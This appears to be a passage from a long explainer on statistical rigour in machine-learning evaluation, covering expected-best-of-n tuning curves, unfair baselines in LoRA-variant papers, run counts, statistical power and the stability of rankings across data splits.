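ImageNet's usual test uses 50,000 images, so even the best of a thousand tries would gain little from luck. The real gains from luck are lower in every row, because models tend to fail on the same examples. Image recognition scores also rose by many points over the years, far more than luck could add on this test.

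The same reasoning applies to an NLP comparison with many thousands of test examples and a lead of several points, where reuse of the test set may have inflated the scores a little but is unlikely to have reversed the result. It does not apply to a lead of 0.4 points on 2,500 film reviews, or to most rankings on a benchmark with 50 tasks, because a single round of selection can produce the whole lead there even if nobody has reused the test set. The two studies tested whether progress across many models holds on new data, which is possible even if the order of the top few entries is mostly due to chance.

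The text used to train large language models may also include the test questions, which can raise the models' scores without any selection. Neither study was designed to measure this effect. It would show up as a drop in accuracy on new questions, but researchers would then have to work out how much of the drop came from memorised answers, how much from selection and how much from harder questions.

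## Does the winner depend on how much each method was tuned?

In the film-review example, picking the best of 20 tries raised the published test score by only about a third of a point, because the 20 models were all of similar quality. A search over hyperparameters can make a much larger difference. A learning rate that is ten times too low can lower a method's score by several points, and researchers who try only a few values may never discover the problem. One method may therefore beat another because its developers searched for longer or over a better range of values.

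### The best score to expect from n trials

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues), which also surveyed EMNLP 2018 papers, proposed that researchers publish a curve of expected validation performance, the average best validation score after n trials. Its method calculates this curve from a single search, so researchers don't have to repeat the whole search many times. The calculation assumes random search, in which researchers draw each configuration independently from the same ranges.

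Suppose the search had N trials, and let F(v) be the share of them that scored v or lower. The best of n new trials is at most v only if all n of them are, which has probability F(v)ⁿ. The probability that the best is exactly v is therefore F(v)ⁿ minus the same expression for scores just below v. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding up gives the estimate:

expected best of n = Σ v × [F(v)ⁿ − F(just below v)ⁿ]

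*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had already used the same argument to derive a formula for the expected best result of n runs. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) repeats the derivation because an equation in *Show Your Work* contains inaccuracies.

In an invented example, methods A and B have five trials each. A's validation scores are 70, 72, 74, 76 and 80, and B's are 76, 76, 77, 77 and 77. With a budget of two trials, B's best score is 76 only if both trials score 76, which has probability 0.4² = 0.16. Its expected best score is therefore 0.16 × 76 + 0.84 × 77 = 76.84. For A, the probabilities that the best score is 70, 72, 74, 76 or 80 are 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, so its expected best score is 76.32.

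| Trials | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.40 | 76.60 |
| 2 | 76.32 | 76.84 |
| 3 | 77.38 | 76.94 |
| 4 | 78.05 | 76.97 |
| 5 | 78.51 | 76.99 |

B leads with one or two trials, and A leads with three or more. A paper that reported only the best validation scores would show 80 for A and 77 for B, which would mislead a reader who has time for only two trials. The estimate for A after five trials is below the 80 that its search reached, because five draws with replacement from its scores would miss the 80 about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

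The curve shows validation scores, and choosing the highest score favors lucky results, so part of the curve's rise is luck. Luck should account for less of the rise in a hyperparameter search, at least until the search has found the good settings, because configurations usually differ more in real quality than the 20 film-review models did.

### How the ranking changes with the budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues tested two classifiers that sort sentences into five grades of sentiment, running 50 trials of each with randomly chosen settings. Logistic regression, a simple method that adds up a weight for each word or short phrase, was ahead with fewer than ten trials. With more trials, a convolutional neural network (CNN), which learns to detect patterns in short stretches of text, overtook it. The best validation accuracy was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the CNN. On the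 task's 1,101 validation sentences, the difference is about eight sentences, too few to establish alone that the CNN is better. But earlier studies had also found that a well-tuned CNN does better than logistic regression.

The next comparison measured the budget in computing time. It involved GloVe, which represents each word by one fixed list of numbers, and ELMo, a pretrained language model that represents a word differently depending on its sentence. An earlier study had found that ELMo works better with its weights frozen than fine-tuned. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues reached the same conclusion on a sentiment task for budgets between about six hours and one day. With ten days, fine-tuning ELMo was better. With less than two hours, GloVe alone beat both versions of ELMo, in part because a GloVe run took only about 27 minutes, so a researcher could fit in four.

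The curves also show how many trials it takes to match a published score. For SciTail, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence supports another, the original paper compared four models and found its own, DGEM, to be the best. Matching the published scores took two trials for the simplest model and 20 for DGEM. With more tuning, all four models did much better than published. The best model depended on the number of trials, although the three neural networks stayed close together.

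BiDAF is a network that answers questions about a passage. Random search would need 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics processor, to match its published validation score on SQuAD, using ranges of settings that Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues chose. BiDAF's developers may have spent less, since they probably tuned by hand and had prior experience. The figure is more useful to someone without that experience who wants to apply BiDAF to new data.

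### Bias, variance and too few trials

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula's estimate is too low on average whenever n is more than one and the scores vary, because the formula samples the observed trials with replacement. When two trials are drawn from method A's five, the same trial is drawn twice one time in five, and the best score is then just that trial's score. The best score averages 76.8 over the ten pairs of distinct trials, and single trials average 74.4, so the formula gives 0.8 × 76.8 + 0.2 × 74.4 = 76.32, the value in the table.

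Tang and colleagues proposed averaging over distinct subsets only. With the N scores sorted from lowest to highest, the j-th score gets the weight C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many searches.

The bias affects comparisons even when two methods have the same number of trials. B's estimate for two trials rises only from 76.84 to 76.90 under the new formula, while A's rises by almost half a point, so B's lead shrinks from 0.52 to 0.10. The original formula underestimates methods more when their scores vary more. Tang and colleagues found a realistic case of this by simulating searches for two networks that sort news articles by topic: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no special mechanism for handling word order, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which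 reads text word by word. The LSTM was harder to tune but did better with enough tuning. In searches of 25 trials, the original formula on average put the MLP ahead for budgets of 20 to 25 trials, although the LSTM was actually ahead at those budgets.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that an estimator can be right on average but far off in most individual searches. Its mean squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, which measures how much the estimate changes from one search to the next. They compared the two estimators with a third, which gives drawing the same trial twice the same probability as drawing any particular pair of different trials. For two trials of method A, it gives 76.0. In their simulation, the unbiased estimator had the highest variance, and the third had the lowest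 variance but the largest bias. The original formula had the smallest mean squared error.

They then checked how often each estimator picks the wrong method. They ran 100 trials each of a CNN and a simpler linear classifier and found the CNN ahead at every budget. In samples of 15 to 30 of these trials, the unbiased estimator wrongly favoured the linear classifier more often than the other two estimators did. Each comparison used a budget equal to the sample size, for example estimating the best of 15 trials from 15 trials. The unbiased estimate is then the highest score in the sample, because 15 trials contain only one subset of 15. The experiment therefore also tested the usual practice of comparing best scores, which was less reliable than the original formula for this pair of methods.

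The choice of formula may matter less than the number of trials. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) took 25 trials each of the MLP and the LSTM from Tang and colleagues' data. The LSTM overtook the MLP after 20 trials under the original formula and after 13 under the unbiased one. With another sample of 25 trials, the LSTM never overtook the MLP under either formula.

A margin of error would let readers see this, but the bootstrap does not give a valid one. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, 95% bootstrap intervals for a budget of 20 trials contained the true value only about 70% of the time, even when computed from 50 trials. Resampling old trials can never produce a better score than the best one already found, so the intervals don't account for the possibility that a better configuration exists.

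Lourie and colleagues solved this by calculating limits for F itself and then raising them to the nth power. They recommend applying the limits to the median best score, which half of all searches would exceed, because a few extreme outcomes can distort the mean. Their bands contain the whole true curve with the stated probability if the scores have a continuous distribution. However, at 80% confidence, researchers need to run about 6.25 times as many trials as the largest budget they want to make a claim about, so a claim about budgets of up to 20 trials requires about 125.

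Lourie and colleagues applied the bands to the pretrained language model DeBERTaV3 and its predecessor, DeBERTa, with 48 trials each on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The bands did not overlap, which the researchers took as strong evidence that DeBERTaV3 is better at all budgets. But by their own rule of thumb, 48 trials support claims only for budgets up to about eight trials.

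### A well-tuned old network beats newer ones

These curves don't help if researchers tune the baseline for only a few trials or copy its settings from an older paper. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tested whether this had happened in language modelling, where a network predicts the next word of a text. They used the same automatic search tool to tune three architectures. These were the LSTM, from 1997, and two architectures from 2016, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and one that a program had found by neural architecture search (NAS).

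The table shows perplexity on the test set of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. A perplexity of 60 means that the network's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better. All the networks have between 24 and 28 million parameters, and the earlier LSTM result is the best from before the study for a network of that size.

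| Architecture | Earlier published result | After new tuning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. When Melis and colleagues retrained their best configurations with new seeds, perplexity varied by about 0.4. They treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable, and the LSTM led both newer architectures by more than that. It also led on a second dataset, with a perplexity of 65.9 against 69.8 for NAS and 75.6 for the RHN. On a third dataset, where networks predict single characters, the LSTM and the RHN were about equal.

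Melis and colleagues think the RHN gained less because its developers had already tuned it more thoroughly, which they consider nearly unavoidable when developing a new model. They could not rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM. They also changed some details of the networks, so the 10.7 points do not come only from better hyperparameter values. But they made each change in all the architectures it applied to, and the newer ones did not keep their lead.

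### The LoRA variants

The same problem has since come up in research on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a way to fine-tune large language models by training far fewer weights. A layer of such a model multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights, W. LoRA freezes W, adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and trains only those two. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin side of B and A (the rank) is 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 weights for that matrix instead of 16.8 million.

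Researchers have proposed dozens of LoRA variants and reported that they outperform plain LoRA. Some of these claims are hard to reconcile. PiSSA starts training from the directions in which the pretrained weight matrix W has its strongest effects, and MiLoRA starts from the weakest. Yet the papers that introduced them each reported gains over plain LoRA on what seem to be the same benchmarks.

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked how 64 papers on LoRA variants had tuned their plain LoRA baseline. They counted the learning rate or the batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each weight update) as tuned if a paper tried at least three values. For the rank, two values were enough. Forty-six papers did not tune the learning rate by this standard, and the study's table lists only two that tuned the batch size. Only one paper met the standard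 for all three settings.

These counts are weak evidence of how thoroughly the other papers tuned. Three learning rates can all be far from the best one, and many papers that tuned reported only the final score, so readers cannot tell whether the search reached each method's best settings. Some of the 46 papers did try two values. The audit covers only papers that fine-tuned the type of model used for chatbots, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete descriptions made some papers hard to classify.

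They then compared plain LoRA with nine variants, using the best learning rate for each method. On mathematics problems with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, all ten methods came within 0.84 points of each other, averaged over three runs. With four of the variants on larger models of up to 13 billion parameters, the best and worst methods differed by 0.43 to 1.81 points, depending on the model and task.

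Their results for another small model, Gemma-3-1B, show how using a single fixed learning rate can put one method ahead. The scores are accuracies on math problems, and the batch size is 64.

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA (%) | PiSSA (%) | PiSSA's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12 | 13.67 | 4.55 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54 | 20.68 | 3.14 |
| 0.00063 | 20.46 | 19.11 | −1.35 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 | −4.30 |
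| Best for each method | 20.46 | 20.68 | 0.22 |

Researchers who fixed the learning rate at 0.0002 for both methods would report a clear win for PiSSA, while those who fixed it at 0.0011 would report one for plain LoRA. When each method uses its best rate, the gap is 0.22 points, much smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was almost 0.8 points for both. Lee and colleagues compared the highest test accuracies, so luck probably raised both scores somewhat, but it should affect the methods about equally.

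The methods need different learning rates because the training loss has higher curvature at some methods' starting points than at others'. If the loss in some direction is ½λθ², where λ is the curvature and θ is the distance from the minimum, a training step with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. The steps approach the minimum only if η is below 2/λ, so higher curvature requires a lower rate. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues measured a curvature about ten times as high at PiSSA's starting point as at plain LoRA's, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about ten times lower. The match is looser for two other variants, which had up to 100 times the curvature of plain LoRA but needed a rate only 18 times lower.

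He, Ye and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, which compared 20 variants at eight learning rates. They fine-tuned a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, and tested it on GSM8K. At the lowest rate, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.06% and plain LoRA 52.82%. At a rate 100 times higher, the best variant scored 75.59% and plain LoRA 75.51%, a difference of one problem out of 1,319. They attribute LoRA-GA's lead at the lowest rate to its initial gradients, which are about 100 times larger than plain LoRA's, so the model still learns at a rate where plain LoRA barely changes it. They used a single random seed, so their data cannot rank methods as close as those at the higher rate, but the seed is unlikely to explain why an 11-point lead disappeared.

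Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, trace the conflicting results for PiSSA and MiLoRA to batch size. On Llama-2-7B, PiSSA did better with large batches and MiLoRA with small ones, and the MiLoRA paper had used smaller batches than the PiSSA paper. Plain LoRA at its best batch size beat both on mathematics problems. Lee and Lee's claim that batch size is the single factor behind the conflicting results is probably too strong. In the Gemma results of Lee, Ko and colleagues, PiSSA and MiLoRA were level with batches of 16, and PiSSA was only 0.66 points ahead with batches of 128. Both studies tuned the learning rate for each batch size, so the effect of batch size may depend on the language model.

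The three studies leave open the possibility that some variants help. Lee, Ko and colleagues point to LoRA-One, whose developers tried a wide range of learning rates and still reported a score about two points higher than plain LoRA's on a Llama model. Some variants may also preserve more of what the model knew before fine-tuning, which accuracy on the new task does not measure. But a lead of a few points at one shared learning rate is weak evidence for a variant, because the choice of rate alone can produce it.

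### What a win shows when budgets differ

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues say that a win supports a method if its tuning budget was no larger than its rival's. If the budget was larger, the extra tuning may explain the win. Their example is the LSTM of Melis and colleagues, which had about 1,500 trials. If a new architecture with 50 trials loses to this LSTM, nobody can tell whether it is worse or just less well tuned. If it wins, more tuning would only increase its lead.

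The rule applies only to a certain range of budgets. In the invented example, method A's expected best after three trials (77.38) is higher than B's after five (76.99). A must also win if both have three, four or five trials, because extra trials cannot lower A's expected best and fewer cannot raise B's. With only one or two trials each, B is better. The result does not settle longer searches, since with 50 trials B might find a configuration better than any in its first five.

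The rule also depends on an accurate count of the trials. The settings in a paper's final search often come from months of earlier experiments with the new method, which researchers rarely count. The LoRA papers show how misleading the count can be. If researchers train a new variant and plain LoRA once each, with the same learning rate, each method nominally gets one trial, and by the rule a win would support the variant. But the shared rate may happen to suit the variant, or its developers may have settled on that rate while working on it. In either case, the variant has an advantage that the trial count doesn't reflect.

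### Why equal trial counts can be unfair

Even if researchers count every trial, the outcome depends on where they search. The Gemma results include 12 learning rates, from 0.000011 to 0.0063. Suppose one group of researchers draws three rates at random from the lower six and another group draws three from the upper six. Applying the formula for the expected best to the published accuracies gives very different results:

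| Range of learning rates | Plain LoRA, expected best of 3 (%) | PiSSA, expected best of 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000011 to 0.0002 | 15.4 | 19.2 |
| 0.00036 to 0.0063 | 18.8 | 17.8 |

Each group gave the two methods the same number of trials and the same range of learning rates, but the groups would disagree about which method is better. More trials would not help the first group, because its range includes none of the learning rates that work well for plain LoRA.

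Using a different range for each method can be fairer, but someone has to choose the ranges. Lourie and colleagues note that any method is quick to tune if the search space is small enough, so "fair comparisons need fair search spaces". They chose their own ranges by intuition and experience, as most researchers do. This gives popular methods an advantage, because people have learned from years of use which values work. For a new method, researchers may need to search a wide range and waste many trials on settings that an experienced user would never try.

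The number of hyperparameters matters too. With five values for each, a grid has 25 configurations for two hyperparameters and 15,625 for six. More efficient search methods need far fewer trials than a grid, so two searches with the same number of trials can differ in how good a configuration they find. Melis and colleagues estimated that a grid would need almost 8,000 trials to come within three perplexity points of what their search tool had found in about 1,500. They calculated this as 6⁵, but five values for each of six hyperparameters make 5⁶ configurations, so the grid would need about twice as many trials as they estimated.

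Trials also differ in how long they take. In the sentiment comparison by Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, training the CNN took 39 seconds on a graphics processor, while logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor. All 50 trials of logistic regression took about as long as two trials of the CNN. Among the LoRA variants that He and colleagues timed, the slowest took 36.5 hours for the same run that took plain LoRA 4.7 hours. In that time, a researcher could have trained plain LoRA with seven different learning rates. Measuring tuning in hours instead of trials corrects for these differences, but it leaves out the time people spend writing and debugging code, which may be much longer for a new method.

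If researchers publish the search range and the score of every trial, readers can spot some unfair comparisons. In the lower range of the Gemma example, plain LoRA's accuracy rises with each increase in the learning rate up to 0.0002, the top of the range, which suggests that a higher rate would do better. PiSSA's accuracy also peaks there, but it has almost levelled off, so PiSSA has much less to gain from a wider search.

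## How many training runs are enough, and what should vary between them?

Even after a fair search for good settings, one run per method is weak evidence about the methods. Researchers can instead train each method many times and compare the two sets of scores. What they change between runs can matter more than how many runs they make.

### Higher on average, or more often ahead

Reimers and Gurevych offer two definitions of "usually better", one of which compares average test scores. Researchers can test the difference between the averages with Welch's t-test. The test needs only each method's mean, variance and number of runs, but it assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed.

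Under the other definition, method A is better if its models beat method B's more than half the time. The usual tests for this are the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks the scores from both methods together, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired runs. Neither assumes a normal distribution. A method can have the higher median and still lose more than half the pairings, so Reimers and Gurevych are not quite right to describe this as a comparison of medians. For example, suppose A scores 81, 85 or 86 with equal probability and B scores 82, 84 or 89. A has the higher median but wins only four of the nine possible pairings.

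Strictly, both definitions also average over new training, validation and test sets drawn from an unlimited supply of data. Most researchers have only one labelled dataset, so they vary only the random seed, and their conclusions apply only to that dataset.

Reimers and Gurevych tried both definitions on the identical methods from their false-positive experiment. With 25 runs a side, between 4.6% and 5.2% of the comparisons were significant on each of the seven tasks, about what a threshold of 0.05 should give. They also measured how far apart the two averages can be by chance. In 95% of cases, the gap in F1 points was no larger than this:

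| Runs averaged on each side | English names (CoNLL 2003) | Events (ACE 2005) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 4.32 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 2.41 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 1.39 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.97 |

The gap between average scores for the same method shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. The 0.83-point gap for single runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.30 points between runs (0.83 divided by 1.96 × √2). For ACE events, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 1.56 points, and even averages of 20 runs can differ by almost a point when the methods are the same.

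### Why six pairs are the minimum, and rarely enough

Reimers and Gurevych recommend at least six models per method for the Wilcoxon test, the fewest that can give a two-sided p-value below 0.05. The test takes the difference in score within each pair of models, one from method A and one from method B, ranks the differences by size, and adds up the ranks of the pairs that A won. If the methods are equally good, each difference is as likely to favour A as B, so with n pairs all 2ⁿ patterns of wins and losses are equally likely. The strongest possible result is that one method wins every pair. A two-sided test counts this result for either method, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.0625 with five pairs and 0.031 with six. A p-value below 0.01 requires at least eight pairs.

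The Mann–Whitney test can reach significance with four runs of each method, because only 2 of the 70 possible orderings put all four scores of one method above all four of the other (2/70 = 0.029).

With six pairs, A has to win them all for the result to be significant. If B wins one, even by the smallest margin of the six, the p-value rises to 0.0625. A method that wins 75% of pairs in the long run will win six in a row only 18% of the time, so six pairs will usually be too few to detect its advantage. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, A would have to win about 96% of pairs in the long run.

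A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. Researchers often treat 80% as the minimum acceptable power. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another. A study of 100 people will find a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but one of 25 people will find it only about 30% of the time.

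Researchers can estimate power before an experiment by simulation. They assume a true difference and a spread, generate thousands of artificial datasets with both, run the planned test on each, and count how often it gives a significant result in the right direction. Choosing the assumed difference is hard, so Card and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

Low power also exaggerates the differences that do reach significance. Suppose A is 0.2 points better than B at finding English names, and researchers train each method five times. Even if they know the spread between runs exactly, they will find a significant lead for A only about 18% of the time. Those leads will average 0.47 points, more than twice the true difference, because smaller leads don't pass the test. If papers report mainly significant results, the published leads will be too large.

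This table shows how power depends on the number of runs, assuming a two-sided t-test at the 0.05 level and normally distributed scores with the same spread for both methods. The last two columns convert the third into F1 points, using the spreads calculated above.

| Runs of each method | Gap needed for significance (standard deviations) | True difference found 80% of the time (standard deviations) | English names (points) | ACE events (points) |
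|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.27 | 3.07 | 0.92 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 2.02 | 0.61 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 1.32 | 0.40 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.32 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 1.3 |

The number of runs needed depends on the comparison. In the film-review example, if the test noise is 0.4 points, like the validation noise, test scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A true lead of 0.4 points is then 0.8 standard deviations, and detecting it reliably takes about 25 runs of each method.

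More training runs do not make up for a small test set. Card and colleagues calculated how far a new model must outscore the best existing one for a statistical test comparing their answers to have 80% power. The required gain was 1.62 points on MRPC, the paraphrase task, which has 1,725 test examples, but papers claiming a new best result had reported an average gain of 0.63. On QQP, a duplicate-question task with 390,965 test examples, the required gain was 0.11 points. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the improvements they collected came from comparisons with adequate power. A hundred training runs on MRPC would average out the randomness of training, but all the models would still be tested on the same 1,725 examples.

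### The argument over varying only the seed

Comparisons that vary only the random seed sample what Bethard calls "a small biased slice" of a method's possible models. If researchers fix the learning rate and change only the seed, they learn how each method performs at that learning rate, but the methods might rank differently at another.

He advises researchers who want to compare the best model from each method to tune the seed along with every other hyperparameter, then compare those two models on bootstrap samples of the test set. For comparing the methods in general, he recommends training many models of each and varying all the hyperparameters, not just the seed, unless the seed is a method's only adjustable setting.

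The advice on best models supports a claim only about the two models being compared. A bootstrap of the test set can show which of them is better, but it does not account for the different best models that another search would produce.

If researchers evaluate a method in general by drawing learning rates at random from a wide range, they will train many models that nobody would use, and the average score will depend on the range they chose. Someone who plans to train a published method with its published settings wants to know what scores those settings give. For that reader, the configuration is part of the method, and runs that vary only the seed are enough, provided that the researchers fixed the configuration in advance and name it in their claim.

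*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, October 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, on the task of judging whether a prompt to a chatbot is safe. The researchers took a learning rate for each method from earlier work and fixed their analysis in advance. They then trained an encoder (a model of the same general type as BERT) with 400 million parameters 15 times with each method.

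| Learning rates | LoRA (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) | Lead of full fine-tuning (points) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From earlier work | 82.57 | 84.63 | 2.06 | 1.17 to 2.95 |
| Chosen by the same search | 84.45 | 84.07 | −0.37 | −0.75 to 0.00 |

(Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe prompts that the model labels correctly.)

Fifteen runs were enough to detect the difference at the original learning rates. With the same averages and spreads but only three runs of each method, the interval would have been about −0.4 to 4.6 points.

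Alderete and colleagues then tried six learning rates for each method, with five seeds at each rate, and chose the rate that did best on validation data. The best rate for both methods was a quarter of the original. When they repeated the comparison at the new rates, full fine-tuning no longer led. They had decided beforehand to call the methods equivalent if the whole interval for the difference between them lay within two points of zero, and it did.

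Both results are sound for the settings they describe, but a reader who took the 2.06 points as a fact about LoRA in general would have been misled. Running a hundred more seeds at the original rates would only have made that reader more confident. This supports Bethard's objection when a paper makes a claim about a method in general. The remedy here was to tune both methods and then vary the seed, which is less than the full sampling of hyperparameters he recommends.

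Tuning also reduced the standard deviation between LoRA runs from 1.99 to 0.65 points, so the average of two runs is as precise as the average of 19 was before tuning.

### Varying several things at once

Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much each source of chance contributes to the variation in results. On five tasks, two of them with BERT, they trained 200 models for each source while holding everything else fixed. The choice of examples for training and testing caused the most variation. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. Researchers who vary only the initial weights therefore leave out the largest source of variation.

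Ideally, they would repeat everything for each run, including the hyperparameter search. With 100 runs and 200 search trials for each, that means training about 20,000 models. A cheaper procedure is to search once and then make 100 runs with the settings it found, or about 300 models in all. Bouthillier and colleagues compared three versions of this cheaper procedure with the ideal one:

| What varies between the 100 runs | Ideal runs that would give an equally precise average |
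|---|---|
| Initial weights only | 2 at best |
| Choice of examples only | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
| Everything except the search | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

It may seem odd that adding sources of chance makes an average more precise. The reason is that runs with something in common tend to err in the same direction. If single scores have variance V and any two of them have correlation ρ, the average of k scores has variance

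V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

More runs shrink the V/k part of the variance, but the other part approaches ρV, where ρ is the correlation between runs. If the correlation is 0.5, the average of any number of runs is no more precise than the average of two independent runs. Varying more things between runs lowers the correlation without adding compute. In their experiments, 100 runs that shared one hyperparameter search took 21 hours, whichever sources of variation were included, while a new search for each run brought the total to 1,070 hours.

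Varying only the seed is still appropriate when the claim is about one dataset and one configuration. Keeping something fixed across runs is a mistake only if the claim is meant to hold when it changes. If the claim is about how the method performs on data of this kind, the data and configuration should vary too, and a handful of runs that differ in more ways can be better evidence than a hundred that differ only in seed.

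Bouthillier and colleagues recommend using the same data splits and seeds for both methods where possible, and comparing their scores within each pair of runs. An easy test set then raises both scores in a pair, so the difference between them varies less.

One proposed rule for deciding whether method A is better than method B uses the probability that A beats B in a single pair of runs. Researchers estimate this probability and calculate a confidence interval for it. They accept A if the whole interval is above 0.5 and its upper end is above 0.75. This rule is fairly lenient, because an interval from 0.51 to 0.80 passes even though the true probability could be barely above one half.

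For 95% power, researchers need 29 runs of each method to detect a true probability of 0.75 that method A beats method B: ((1.645 + 1.645)/(√6 × 0.25))² = 28.9. They need about 180 to detect a probability of 0.6. In simulations with 50 runs, the rule gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of real improvements. Comparing one run of each method and accepting A only if it led by about as much as a typical published improvement gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of real improvements.

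### Do rankings hold on new splits of the data?

Many NLP datasets come with a standard split into training, validition and test data, which researchers reuse for decades. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) checked whether rankings on one such split hold on others. They chose nine part-of-speech taggers from 2000 to 2018, programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Each tagger's developers had reported state-of-the-art accuracy on the same split of *Wall Street Journal* text from the Penn Treebank. Three taggers would not compile or run properly, leaving six.

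On the standard split, the six taggers ranked in the published order, and every difference was significant. Gorman and Bedrick then split the sentences at random 20 times, in about the same proportions as the standard split, and retrained all six taggers each time. They did the same with OntoNotes, which contains much of the same text with corrected labels. The table shows in how many of the 20 random splits the newer or higher-ranked tagger did significantly better.

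| Comparison | Penn Treebank | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| Collins over TnT | 20 | 20 |
| LAPOS over Collins | 20 | 7 |
| Stanford over LAPOS | 1 | 0 |
| NLP4J over Stanford | 19 | 20 |
| Flair over NLP4J | 20 | 20 |

Most of the ranking held up. The exception on both datasets was the Stanford tagger, which had beaten LAPOS by 97.35% to 97.22% on the standard split. Gorman and Bedrick conclude that such a lead is "overfit to the standard split" and not a real improvement. That is probably too strong for the Penn Treebank, where the Stanford tagger was ahead on 18 of the 20 random splits, though usually by too little to pass a significance test that they had made stricter to allow for 20 comparisons. A small real lead would produce this pattern. The lead is harder to defend on OntoNotes, where the Stanford tagger was behind on 14 splits. The 20 splits also reuse the same sentences, so they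 are not 20 independent pieces of evidence.

Randomly splitting individual sentences changes the task slightly, because parts of the same article end up in both training and test data. In the standard split, "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article but only once in the test set. Accuracy rose a little with random splits in this study. Randomly assigning whole articles instead would test a tagger on unseen articles, but neither kind of random split tests it on text from another source.

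### How much seeds matter in recent fine-tuning

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 language-understanding tasks. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.07 points on QQP to 18.22 on SuperGLUE's version of RTE. The paper reports these figures as "variance", but its formula takes a square root, so they are standard deviations.

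The RTE figure probably reflects failed runs. Average accuracy was 69.6%. If two of the five models always gave the less common answer, they would each score 47.3% on RTE's validation set. If the other three averaged 84.5%, the overall average and standard deviation would almost exactly match those reported. That 84.5% is close to the 84.0% average that Zhou and colleagues got on the version of RTE in the older GLUE benchmark. In a case like this, readers would learn much more from the five individual scores than from a mean and standard deviation.

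Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, used 100 seeds per model on three tasks: judging the sentiment of financial news, detecting false statements, and answering yes-or-no questions. In 9 of 11 cases, the F1 scores of models such as BERT and RoBERTa had a standard deviation above 7.5 points. In the papers on which they based the study, researchers had claimed that one of these models beat another because it scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher.

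Yuan and Zobel conclude that such claims are invalid unless researchers analyse the effect of seeds. That is right for single runs at settings like theirs, but they did not tune the settings for each model, which may have inflated the spread. They answer that researchers should not pick a seed after seeing the results. This is a fair point about seeds, but it does not apply to learning rates, which anyone using these models would tune. In the experiment by Alderete and colleagues, LoRA's spread shrank by two thirds after tuning, so the spread for well-tuned models may be much smaller than 7.5 points.

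Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that their three Greek runs differed from one another by more than any effect of data or training procedure they had measured, and they calculated how many runs they would have needed. Detecting a difference of 6.3 points, the largest in any single comparison, with 90% power would have taken about 11 runs of each version, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points would have taken about 40, both more than they could do.

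Even these numbers are guesses, because they depend on a standard deviation of 4.4 points estimated from three runs. The 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. At the lower end, three runs of each version would be enough to detect the 6.3-point difference, and at the upper end about 400 would be needed.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos did find evidence of one effect on accuracy. They had trained 15 versions of one model during the project. The six trained only on examples with written-out reasoning averaged 73.6, and the nine that went through a further phase including ordinary conversations averaged 66.7. The reasoning-only versions scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairings. If the two groups were interchangeable, a gap this large would arise by chance with a probability of 0.0008. But the versions also used different editions of the training data, and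 nobody had assigned the editions at random. Comparing only versions trained on the same edition allows just 16 arrangements and gives p = 0.125. The effect is plausible, but a planned experiment with balanced editions would be much stronger evidence.

### What a group with one or three runs can claim

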